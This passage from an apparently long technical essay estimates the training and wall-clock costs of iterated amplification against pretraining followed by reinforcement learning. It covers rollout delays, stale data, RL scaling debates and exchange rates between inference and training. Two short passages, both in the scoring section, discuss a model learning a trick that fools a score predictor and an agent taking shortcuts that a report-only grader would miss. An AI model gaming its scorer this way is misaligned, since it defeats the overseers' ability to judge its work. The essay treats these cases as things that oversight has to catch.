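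Training can take much longer when each example is a task with many steps, because the same history appears in the data many times. In *AgentJet* (2026), a training update on everyday computer tasks took 2,160 seconds on average. Merging the repeated text cut this to 346 seconds.

Having the model write extra guidance for its own training adds a smaller delay. In *STEPS* (2026), a model annotated its own reasoning and then acted as its own teacher, which added 22 to 27 seconds to steps that otherwise took 117 to 131 seconds. The researchers did this in only 40 of 300 steps, so the whole run took less than 3% longer. Doing it in every step would have made the run 18% to 21% longer.

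Waiting for people could also lengthen each round. If H′ needed 10,000 new human examples before each round, at five minutes each, 100 people would need more than eight hours to produce them.

### Hundreds of rounds

A short delay in each round adds up over many rounds. AlphaGo Zero's 1,160 iterations took 40 days, or about 50 minutes each. The table shows how long different numbers of rounds would take, including the 48 needed for a hundredfold gain at 10% per round.

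| Rounds | 1 hour each | 5 hours each | 1 day each | 90 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 hours | 1 day | 5 days | 1.2 years |
| 48 | 2 days | 10 days | 48 days | 12 years |
| 1,160 | 48 days | 8 months | 3.2 years | 286 years |

A language model in commercial use can realistically be updated every five hours. *Real-time RL for Composer* describes Cursor doing this with its coding model, and the five hours include the time to gather data from users, train and deploy. Because the training data comes from users, the cycle doesn't include any time for running a tree of model calls.

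The 90-day column is closer to the case where developers pretrain a new model in every round. In a comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a member of the research group Epoch AI wrote that large runs often took up to 90 days, giving Llama 3 (2024) as an example. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Extrapolating at that rate from 90 days in mid-2024 gives about 200 days by the end of 2026. A developer could complete four 90-day rounds in a year, but fewer than two 200-day rounds.

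Epoch AI expects the growth to stop at around nine months, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose these improvements raise the progress made per day at a continuous rate g. A run of length L that has to end on a fixed date then makes progress proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at threefold a year and hardware progress, for the same price, at 1.35-fold. That makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On Epoch AI's trend, frontier runs would reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

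Likewise, if a developer's series of rounds takes much more than nine months, a rival who starts later from a better pretrained model may overtake it. To fit into 8.6 months, each round could take at most 5.4 hours if there were 1,160 rounds, or about five and a half days if there were 48. This limit is loose because developers can add chips or improve the method between rounds.

Meeting it with more than one or two rounds almost certainly means either continuing to train the same model or restarting each round from the same pretrained model, as Schröder did. Neither option repeats the months of pretraining.

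### Waiting for the slowest rollouts

Reinforcement learning for language models already alternates repeatedly between generation and training, so it offers the best measurements of these delays. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation takes up 50% to 80% of each training step. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 83.1% on reasoning tasks.

Much of that time is spent waiting for a few long rollouts. In Hu and colleagues' data, the longest 1% of outputs were more than ten times the median length. In one of Sheng and colleagues' tests, rollouts took 290 seconds on average, but the slowest took 828. On a coding task in *Heddle* (2026), the slowest rollout took more than four times as long as the median. *Seer* (2025) found that the final phase, when only the long rollouts are still running, can take nearly half of all generation time.

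Adding chips does little to speed up the longest rollouts. Memory traffic limits generation, so a chip generating eight texts at once produces each token hardly any faster than a chip generating 64. Spreading the unfinished rollouts across more chips therefore leaves each one about as slow as before. Sheng and colleagues also tried giving each copy of the model more chips, which reduced the delay only slightly. *Part II* (2025), which describes a training system called ROLL Flash, also reports that extra chips shortened training but barely sped up the longest rollouts.

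Amplification makes long waits more common because each target depends on several calls. Suppose 1% of calls take ten times as long as the rest. With five parallel subquestions, 4.9% of targets wait for a slow call, and the average time to get all the subanswers rises from 20 seconds to 29. With 100 subquestions, 63% of targets wait for a slow call, and the average rises to 134 seconds.

Larger rounds reduce the total delay. While X stays fixed, a chip that finishes one target can start on another, so most chips stay busy until the end of the generation phase. If each round ended with a wait of 828 seconds, the waits would add 11 days to a run of 1,160 rounds but only 11 hours to a run of 48.

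### Generating and training at the same time

Developers can avoid some of the waiting with asynchronous training, in which some chips train the model while others keep generating data with slightly older weights. This doesn't reduce the total work, so it saves time only by using idle chips or adding new ones. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues kept the time per training step unchanged by adding a parallel worker.

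Hu and colleagues' system runs several versions of the model at once:

1. Each rollout finishes with the version that started it.
2. Training begins as soon as enough rollouts are complete, without waiting for the rest.
3. After each update, new rollouts use the latest version.
4. Chips move from old versions to the new one as the old rollouts finish.

With a 32-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, the system processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training, which waits for every rollout. On 4,096 chips, with a model of about 500 billion parameters, generation became 3.6 times faster on mathematics and tool use and up to 6.2 times faster on agent tasks. If generation had taken 80% of each step and the other work still ran after it, a 6.2-fold gain would make the whole step about three times as fast. When the researchers switched off the scheduler that reassigns chips,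 generation took 2.3 times as long as in synchronous training.

Processing more tokens per second doesn't necessarily speed up learning by the same factor. On mathematics tasks, Sheng and colleagues' asynchronous system processed on average 2.56 times as many tokens per second as a synchronous one, and up to about 5.5 times as many. But the model's rewards rose only 1.77 times as fast with 7 billion parameters and 1.59 times as fast with 32 billion. The other asynchronous systems they tested generated text faster than the synchronous one but learned more slowly.

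In iterated amplification, X must be accurate enough on one level of questions before it can be used to produce targets for the next. Overlapping work can keep chips busy while X learns a level, but the levels still have to be completed in order, which limits how much time overlap can save.

### How old data affects learning

Staleness is the lag between the model that generates a rollout and the model that trains on it. It builds up while the rollout is being generated and while the rollout waits to be used. In controlled tests, *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that allowing more staleness slowed early learning.

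Larger lags can do lasting damage. In *GAC* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 53.8% on reasoning tests after training on fresh data. With rollouts up to 16 updates old, it scored 4 to 5 points lower under existing methods for handling old data. At a lag of 32 updates, training with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, collapsed. Correcting the updates raised the 16-update score to 53.7%, so such corrections can recover much of the loss.

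*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) traces one training collapse, with data 10 steps old, to the way training adjusts for stale data. This adjustment gives more weight to rollouts that the current model would be likely to produce. As the current model moves away from the old one, a few rollouts can receive almost all the weight. Each update then depends on very little data and may push the model far in the wrong direction.

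Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how stale the generating model can get before training becomes unstable. They varied the number of updates between refreshes of that model and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes. Refreshing the model a quarter as often would therefore require updates about a quarter the size. If learning slowed in proportion, training would need four times as many updates, which could cancel out the time saved by overlapping generation with training.

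Reducing the learning rate may only postpone a collapse. Among the runs that failed, the number of updates before collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. A developer could therefore see many rounds of steady improvement in a run that was already unstable. Song and colleagues tested GRPO without any correction for old data, so better methods may tolerate more of it.

According to *ReFlow* (2026), training still has to wait for the slowest rollouts if the lag is small, but a large lag destabilises it. *Seer* notes that many practitioners still prefer synchronous training for this reason. Iterated amplification may be less sensitive to lag if X imitates the amplified answers, because an old answer is still a valid example from a slightly weaker system. Lag should then mainly slow progress. If X trains on scores instead, it also risks collapse.

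### Longer tasks

A round can't end until every task in it is finished, unless developers leave a long task for a later round. According to figures from the evaluation group METR, republished by Globaia, by April 2026 the best agents could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person roughly 17 hours, and this task length was doubling every 129 days. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

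The 17 hours are human working time, and agents may finish much sooner. If an agent took a tenth as long, a 17-hour task would take 1.7 hours, and 1,160 rounds would take at least 82 days. After two more doublings of task length, or about eight and a half months, each task would take 6.8 hours at the same ratio, and the rounds would take 329 days. If parallel agents saved as much time as they did in Moonshot's web searches, the 329 days would fall to between 73 and 110.

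Distillation could shorten these tasks further, but it doesn't speed up work outside the model. If a task includes a two-hour software test that can't be split up, every round that waits for the test takes at least two hours, and 1,160 such rounds take 97 days.

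## What pretraining followed by reinforcement learning costs

Like iterated amplification, pretraining followed by reinforcement learning repeatedly generates text and trains on it, so it already includes some of the work that makes iterated amplification seem compute-intensive. The total compute it uses depends on the size of the pretraining run and of the reinforcement-learning stage, which has grown quickly since 2024.

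### A pretraining run

Suppose a developer trains the hypothetical model from the earlier examples, with 100 billion active parameters, on 17 trillion tokens of text. By the training rule, this takes

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The frontier budget of 10²⁶ FLOP in those examples is about ten times as large. The developer could use it up by training the same model on 170 trillion tokens, or by making both the model and the training text about 3.2 times as large.

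Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost about $6 million, at a typical price of $2 per GPU-hour. At the same price per FLOP, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $20 million and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP about $200 million. The 10²⁵ FLOP run would take about 30 days on 10,000 chips, each running at 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

Most of this compute goes into learning, because people have already written most of the text. Pretraining on model-written text already includes some generation of the kind amplification needs.

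### How much compute frontier models take

The most recent disclosure is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports him as stating that most of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning, based on a clarification by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish.

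Because the claim covers only "most" Claude models, the largest could exceed 10²⁶ FLOPs, as one reply to backslashN pointed out. Other developers may also need more. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that Anthropic can't see its rivals' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. 10²⁶ FLOPs is therefore a reasonable round number for a frontier run, but a particular model could need several times more or less.

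Kaplan thinks that algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get the same result from less compute, has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he even thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

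Counting only single training runs leaves out the compute used for experiments. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that developing a reasoning model might take far more compute than its main training run. Amplification would also need experiments, probably more at first, because developers have years of practice with pretraining followed by reinforcement learning.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute that the 10% goal allows for amplification. If the ordinary route comes to need 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, the allowance falls from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴. Amplification keeps pace if the same improvements also reduce the compute needed to generate its targets and learn from them. An improvement that helps only with learning from human-written text would lower the ordinary route's compute but not the compute that amplification adds.

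### What a reinforcement-learning step uses

A reinforcement-learning step uses compute to generate rollouts, usually several per problem, score them, and update the model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, with 14 billion parameters, is a small example with public numbers. Epoch AI counts 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 rollouts per problem. If a rollout averaged 10,000 tokens, which Epoch AI estimated from a chart, each step produced 5.1 million tokens and the whole run about 460 million. Training on those tokens took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the training rule, and generating them brings the total to about 5 × 10¹⁹.

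Each rollout token therefore takes at least 8 FLOP per parameter, compared with 6 for a token of existing text. The gap in chip time is much wider, because generation uses the hardware inefficiently and long rollouts leave other chips idle.

Scoring takes very little compute when a program can do it by running a test or comparing two numbers. If a model of the same size has to read the whole rollout, grading adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which raises the total from 8 to 10. Developers already spend this extra compute when they train on tasks without an automatic check.

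The model also learns nothing from many rollouts. GRPO, the algorithm whose collapses Song and colleagues studied, compares each rollout's score with the average for the same problem. If a group of eight rollouts all succeed or all fail, their scores don't differ and the model can't learn from them. This happens in fewer than 1% of groups for a problem the model solves half the time. All eight rollouts fail in 43% of groups for a problem it solves one time in ten, and in 92% for one it solves one time in a hundred. Developers have to pick problems of suitable difficulty or spend compute on many useless rollouts.

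### The growing share of reinforcement learning

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending on reinforcement learning was still small at every company, and that raising it from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. OpenAI had by then announced o3, which it trained with ten times as much compute as its first reasoning model, o1. Epoch AI interprets the tenfold increase as referring only to reinforcement learning compute.

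Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, suggests that reinforcement learning may have added about 1% to the cost of pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3. OpenAI has not confirmed either number. The estimates for other models from 2025 vary enormously:

| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% |
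| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% |
| Grok 4 | not published | about 100% |

The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 assumes that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens. It has 37 billion active parameters, so at 8 FLOP per parameter per token the total is 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which agrees with the table. The figure for Grok 4 is Ord's reading of a chart that xAI showed when it launched the model in July 2025.

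The two lowest percentages are a misleading guide to the frontier. Before reinforcement learning, Phi-4-reasoning trained on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Other developers had already done the reinforcement learning needed to produce those examples, and the percentages don't include it.

In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite using equal compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning but were probably close. The leading developers do not appear to have published the split for their 2026 models. If a Claude model took less than Kaplan's figure of 10²⁶ FLOP in total and half of that went to reinforcement learning, that stage took less than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

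Capability scores show why developers were willing to spend more. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. 机器之心 gives these losses for OpenAI's models, along with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
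| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of the others but still scored below both reasoning models. The reasoning models also write much more before they answer, so part of their advantage comes from using extra compute on each query.

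### How to divide a budget between the two stages

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off on chess, where models small enough to train many times can still play reasonably well. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was correct.

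With a fixed compute budget and model size, more pretraining gives reinforcement learning a better start but leaves less compute for it. Shen and colleagues tried 36 combinations. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Extra reinforcement learning couldn't make up for a weak start at small budgets, while further pretraining brought diminishing gains at larger ones.

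They then fitted a formula for R, the success rate on a single attempt at puzzles of intermediate difficulty:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute for reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ FLOP. The first term is the success rate at C_ref, and it is higher for models with lower loss. The second term adds g each time reinforcement-learning compute grows tenfold. Models trained on more tokens had a larger g, so pretraining improved both their success rate at C_ref and how much they gained from additional reinforcement-learning compute.

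Shen and colleagues used the formula to compare budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP. They estimated that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning was about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one.

A simplified calculation shows why the share can be this large even when reinforcement learning is the less efficient stage. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds h points, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds g, and neither number changes. The best split is the one where an extra FLOP gains the same amount in either stage. That requires h / C_pre = g / C_RL, so

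share for reinforcement learning = g / (g + h)

If a tenfold increase in compute helps three times as much in pretraining as in reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning should still get a quarter of the compute, whatever the total. That share rises with total compute only if the gain from reinforcement learning grows relative to the gain from pretraining, as it did in the chess experiments.

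Applying the chess result to frontier models is risky, since 10²⁶ FLOP is 100,000 times the largest budget that Shen and colleagues considered. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, going from 50 million to 680 million parameters takes about 185 times the compute, so the best share rose by about 3.5 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. If that rise continued from around 10²⁰ FLOP to 10²⁶, the best share would reach about half, but there is little reason to expect the trend to stay linear over that range.

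The formula describes only the middle of an S-shaped curve and has no ceiling, so with enough compute it predicts success rates above 100%. Shen and colleagues call the relationship between pretraining and g a local trend, and found that it weakened when strong models approached the top score on easy puzzles. They also tested a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics. Pretraining again predicted both the level and the speed of improvement, but the test did not establish the best split for mathematics.

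The best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning also depends on what developers measure. When the models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger ones, and extra pretraining often helped more. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning made some correct moves that the models had rarely chosen much more likely, but it also strengthened their preference for some wrong moves. This resembles Strozzi's finding that training made a model more dependable without widening the range of tasks it could solve. An amplified system that picks the best of many attempts might therefore benefit from a larger share of pretraining than an ordinary model would.

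Forecasts for reinforcement learning have worked over smaller increases in compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions for runs with up to 100 times more compute in two computer-game environments, but in one of them the best model size did not rise steadily with compute.

### Ord's argument that reinforcement learning is inefficient

Ord argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive for developers to scale up much further. Part of the argument, set out in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), is about how much information a model receives per unit of compute.

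In pretraining, each token provides at most about 16 bits of information, because it is one of perhaps 100,000 possible tokens. Ord estimates that the real figure is about 3 bits for most of the run, because the model can already predict much of the text.

In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check, the model receives at most one bit, and only at the end of the rollout. A 10,000-token rollout therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a million-token rollout at most 0.000001. These limits are 30,000 and 3 million times less than 3 bits per token. Ord gives a rounder range of 1,000 to 1,000,000, which also covers shorter rollouts.

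A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, the result is more predictable and carries 0.47 bits on average. At 99%, it carries 0.08 bits.

Ord cautioned that the figures are upper limits on what the model could learn, and that it may learn much less in either stage. Partial credit could provide more than one bit. The information also differs in value, since learning whether a solution works may be far more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty online comment. His best guess was that models would still improve greatly at the tasks they practised, but that fewer of those gains would carry over to other subjects.

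For iterated amplification, this argument is a reason to train X by imitation rather than on scores. When X imitates an amplified answer, it can learn from every token of that answer. In the cost ledger's example, 11,000 tokens of reading and writing produce a 1,000-token target. Even if each token of the target provides only 0.1 bits of new information, X receives 100 bits. A pass-or-fail rollout that also uses 11,000 tokens provides at most one bit. If the amplified system only returns a score, X receives little more information than it would in ordinary reinforcement learning.

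Ord based the second part of the argument on charts from OpenAI. In the chart for o1, 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33% to 66%. In a later chart covering o1 and o3, 10,000 times more compute raised it from about 26% to 88%. Both are gains of roughly 16 percentage points per tenfold increase. Ord combined this with rough estimates of the benefit of longer reasoning, and concluded that reinforcement learning compute would have to increase a millionfold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute.

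He said progress had been rapid up to that point because the starting base was tiny. The table uses his example, in which reinforcement learning begins at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold each time.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining | Total training compute, with pretraining = 1 | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% |
| 100% | 2 | 82% |
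| 1,000% | 11 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds almost nothing to the total cost of training, but once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected one more jump in reasoning ability before further scaling became expensive. He also believed that pretraining had stalled, so he worried that developers might no longer have a way to turn more compute into more intelligence.

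### Replies to Ord

One reader objected that a constant inefficiency can't explain why performance rises so slowly. Suppose performance follows a + b log₁₀ C. If reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much compute for the same result, performance becomes

a + b log₁₀(C / 10,000) = (a − 4b) + b log₁₀ C

The whole curve is lower, but each tenfold increase still adds b. Ord agreed that low information efficiency did not fully explain the shallow slope.

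Rollouts that get longer during training would flatten the curve, because they make training progressively less efficient. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of steps so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A developer with 100 times the compute can then run only 10 times as many steps, which halves the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. DeepSeek-R1's rollouts grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training, so this probably explains part of the pattern. In iterated amplification, the compute per target stays constant if each round adds one level of splitting and the calls stay the same length.

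The evidence for the slope is also thin, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart, and Ord had only a few data points. Better algorithms can make the slope much steeper. In one comparison at far smaller scale, a newer method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from the same increase in compute. OpenAI also had little reason to save compute on reinforcement learning while it was such a small part of the total.

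Epoch AI also responds to Ord's argument that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models reason for longer, which users must pay for every time. It points out that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the total cost.

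Distillation, in which smaller models learn to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, is one reason for the fall. Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. That would be a problem for iterated amplification too, since distillation produces X in every round.

### Progress since Ord's forecast

Pretraining progress resumed after stalling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) argues from the same data that pretraining still has room to improve.

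Anthropic's models show a similar change. According to 机器之心, pretraining loss stayed at 0.279 for three successive Claude Sonnet models up to February 2025, then fell to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. The capability score rose from 140.5 for the last of those Sonnet models to 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

Growth in capabilities accelerated before Ord wrote. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. This acceleration roughly coincides with the shift to reinforcement learning, and it fits Ord's account of large early gains and a more optimistic account equally well.

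Ord's broader worry now looks mistaken, because models have continued to improve quickly. His narrower claim, that scaling up reinforcement learning alone comes to require enormous amounts of compute, remains open. Better algorithms and better pretraining account for much of the recent progress, and Radar Digital notes that capability scores did not accelerate as sharply as pretraining loss in 2026. If most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, their developers never needed close to another millionfold increase in compute.

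### What to charge to amplification

Suppose reinforcement learning takes a quarter of a 10²⁶ FLOP budget. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, generating the rollouts takes a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute, or about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is enough for the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model to generate about 31 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as it was trained on in the pretraining run at the start of this section. Only generation beyond that amount counts towards amplification's overhead.

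Generating a 10,000-token rollout and learning from it takes 80,000 FLOP per parameter. If the task has no automatic check and a model of the same size has to grade the rollout, reading it and writing 1,000 tokens takes another 22,000, for a total of 102,000.

If an amplified grader replaces the ordinary one, five copies each read a fifth of the rollout and write 1,000 tokens of comments, then a final call reads the comments and writes a 1,000-token verdict. This takes 42,000 FLOP per parameter, 20,000 more than the ordinary grader. The difference adds about 20% to the compute for reinforcement learning and, if the number of rollouts stays the same, about 5% to the whole training budget. Counting the rollouts and updates as part of amplification too would raise that 5% to 30%.

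The small overhead depends on the five copies being able to divide the reading. If each copy has to read the whole rollout without a shared cache, the amplified grader takes 122,000 FLOP per parameter. Reinforcement learning then takes nearly twice as much compute, and the overhead on the whole budget rises to about 25%.

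## Comparing the two budgets

In training a frontier model, amplification could either score rollouts that ordinary reinforcement learning would generate anyway or supply capability that developers would otherwise get from a larger pretraining run. The overhead is easier to estimate for scoring, because ordinary training still produces most of the model's capability.

### Scoring rollouts

If amplification only scores rollouts, three numbers determine its overhead:

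overhead = r × f × c

Here r is reinforcement learning's share of the ordinary training budget, f is the fraction of rollouts that the amplified system scores, and c is the compute for scoring one rollout divided by the compute for generating it and learning from it. If the ordinary route already uses a model as a grader, c should count only the extra compute that the amplified grader needs. For the five-copy grader described earlier, whose copies divide the reading, c is about 0.2. With r = 0.25 and f = 1, that gives the same 5% as before.

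The table uses r = 0.4, a plausible share for a frontier developer.

| Rollouts scored | c = 0.2 | c = 3 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 12% | 40% |
| 100% | 8% | 120% | 400% |

For a 10,000-token rollout, c = 3 corresponds to a grader that reads and writes about 120,000 tokens. Ten copies of X would use roughly that much if each read the whole rollout and wrote 1,000 tokens of comments, and a final call then read all the comments. A grader with c = 10 would use about 33 copies in the same way. Neither grader is unreasonably large for a task that no single person can judge, so the 400% in the bottom corner is a realistic risk.

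Here c is measured against the compute for both generating a rollout and learning from it, and generation alone takes only a quarter of that. A grader that uses three times as much compute as generation therefore has a c of 0.75, and scoring a tenth of the rollouts with it adds 3%, rather than the 12% it would add if c were 3. The overhead in chip time may also be lower than the table suggests, because graders read far more text than they write.

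### How few rollouts could need an amplified score

With r = 0.4, f × c must be at most 0.25 to meet Christiano's 10% goal. A grader with c = 3 could then score about 8% of rollouts, and one with c = 10 could score only 2.5%.

Christiano's argument for a small overhead, in the comments on *Three kinds of competitiveness*, relies on keeping f low when scoring takes a lot of compute. He suggested doing this with semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for only a minority of its rollouts. He had in mind tasks where the model mostly has to learn how to manipulate the environment. A software agent, for example, has to learn how to search files, run programs and recover from error messages. It can learn much of this from how the computer responds, without anyone judging whether the finished program is what the user wanted.

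f can be small only if X learns something from the unscored rollouts. In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts without scores, so developers would have no reason to generate such groups, and f would in effect be 1. To lower f, they would need another way for X to learn from unscored rollouts, such as predicting what the environment will do next, automatic checks on parts of the task, or a separate model that predicts the amplified score.

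A score predictor also uses compute. If it is as large as X and reads every rollout, it adds a quarter to the compute for reinforcement learning, which is a 10% overhead when r = 0.4. A predictor a tenth the size adds only 1%, so scoring a tenth of the rollouts at c = 3 would bring the total overhead to 13%. If the ordinary route already trains and runs a predictor like this, it adds almost no extra compute.

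The predictor also has to stay accurate while X learns to get high scores from it. Suppose 1% of X's rollouts use a trick that fools the predictor. In a step of 512 rollouts, the amplified system scores about 51, and there is a 60% chance that none of those use the trick. Over five steps, that chance falls to about 8%. Sampling a tenth of the rollouts should catch a trick like this before long, if the amplified system can detect it. Developers would need a higher f when X changes quickly, or to catch tricks that are rare but serious.

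Long tasks could reduce c instead. Suppose an agent processes a million tokens and produces a 20,000-token report. Ten copies of X each read the report and write 1,000 tokens of comments, and a final call combines them. This takes about 220,000 tokens, so c is only 0.055, and scoring every rollout adds about 2% to the whole budget. But a grader that reads only the report can't tell whether the agent took an unacceptable shortcut. If all ten copies read the full million tokens, the overhead rises to 100%.

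### The exchange rate between inference and training

The calculation is different if amplification has to make X more capable. Amplification then competes with pretraining a larger model, so comparing the two requires an estimate of how much extra compute at inference, when a model answers questions, gives the same improvement as a given amount of extra training.

The most direct measurement comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, for which Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones varied the size of the networks, the length of training and the number of positions that the search examined before each move, from 1 to 512. On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training compute let a player perform equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to the minimum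 of one position per move.

Jones had expected compute to be much more effective at inference than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He suggested that this is because search only has to find a good move for the current position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. Training takes more compute, but it helps with every later question.

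Ord extended the idea to language models in early 2025. Citing Jones and a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson for Epoch AI, he wrote that a tenfold increase in inference often helps as much as 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of pretraining, which is a factor of about 3 to 10. He proposed a rule of thumb in which each order of magnitude of inference counts as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining. To match a tenfold increase in pretraining, inference therefore has to grow by

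10^(1 / 0.7) = 10^1.43 ≈ 27

The two ends of Ord's range give 100 and 10 instead of 27, and Jones's measurement gives 15. In a later essay, Ord estimated roughly a 1,000-fold increase in inference for a 100-fold increase in training, or 32-fold for a tenfold increase. He attributed that estimate to both Jones and Epoch AI, but Jones's ratio gives only a 225-fold increase in inference for a 100-fold increase in training. Any estimate beyond the game of Hex is therefore a rough judgment, uncertain by at least a factor of three in either direction.

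Scaling inference looks far more efficient than scaling reinforcement learning. Ord concluded from OpenAI's charts that matching a threefold increase in inference takes ten times as much reinforcement learning. In support, he noted that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same results on two benchmarks. This would fit if OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, which the company hasn't confirmed. On that pattern, a 30-fold amplification factor would be worth about a 900-fold increase in reinforcement learning, though this figure rests on the same thin evidence as Ord's other estimates for reinforcement learning.

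### Where the exchange rate breaks down

No fixed exchange rate between training and inference can hold for every task. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that, when a model can solve a task at all, extra inference is often a better use of compute than extra reinforcement learning. But it points out that training also lets a model do tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference. Those tasks have no exchange rate, at least with the usual ways of spending extra inference. Splitting a question among copies of X might do better, but nobody has measured a rate for it.

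Ord also wrote that many techniques for using more inference plateaued, and that getting past those plateaus took substantial research. Extra inference helped most on problems with checkable answers and problems that people solve through long, methodical reasoning. With these limits, a 27-fold increase in inference might help a system considerably in a mathematics competition but very little in judging economic policy.

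*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model in which a system draws several candidate answers and uses a reward function to choose among them. Spending extra compute on more candidates is better than spending it on training when the reward function is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. Iterated amplification is meant for hard tasks without a reliable reward function, so the result is a reason to expect a worse rate than in Hex.

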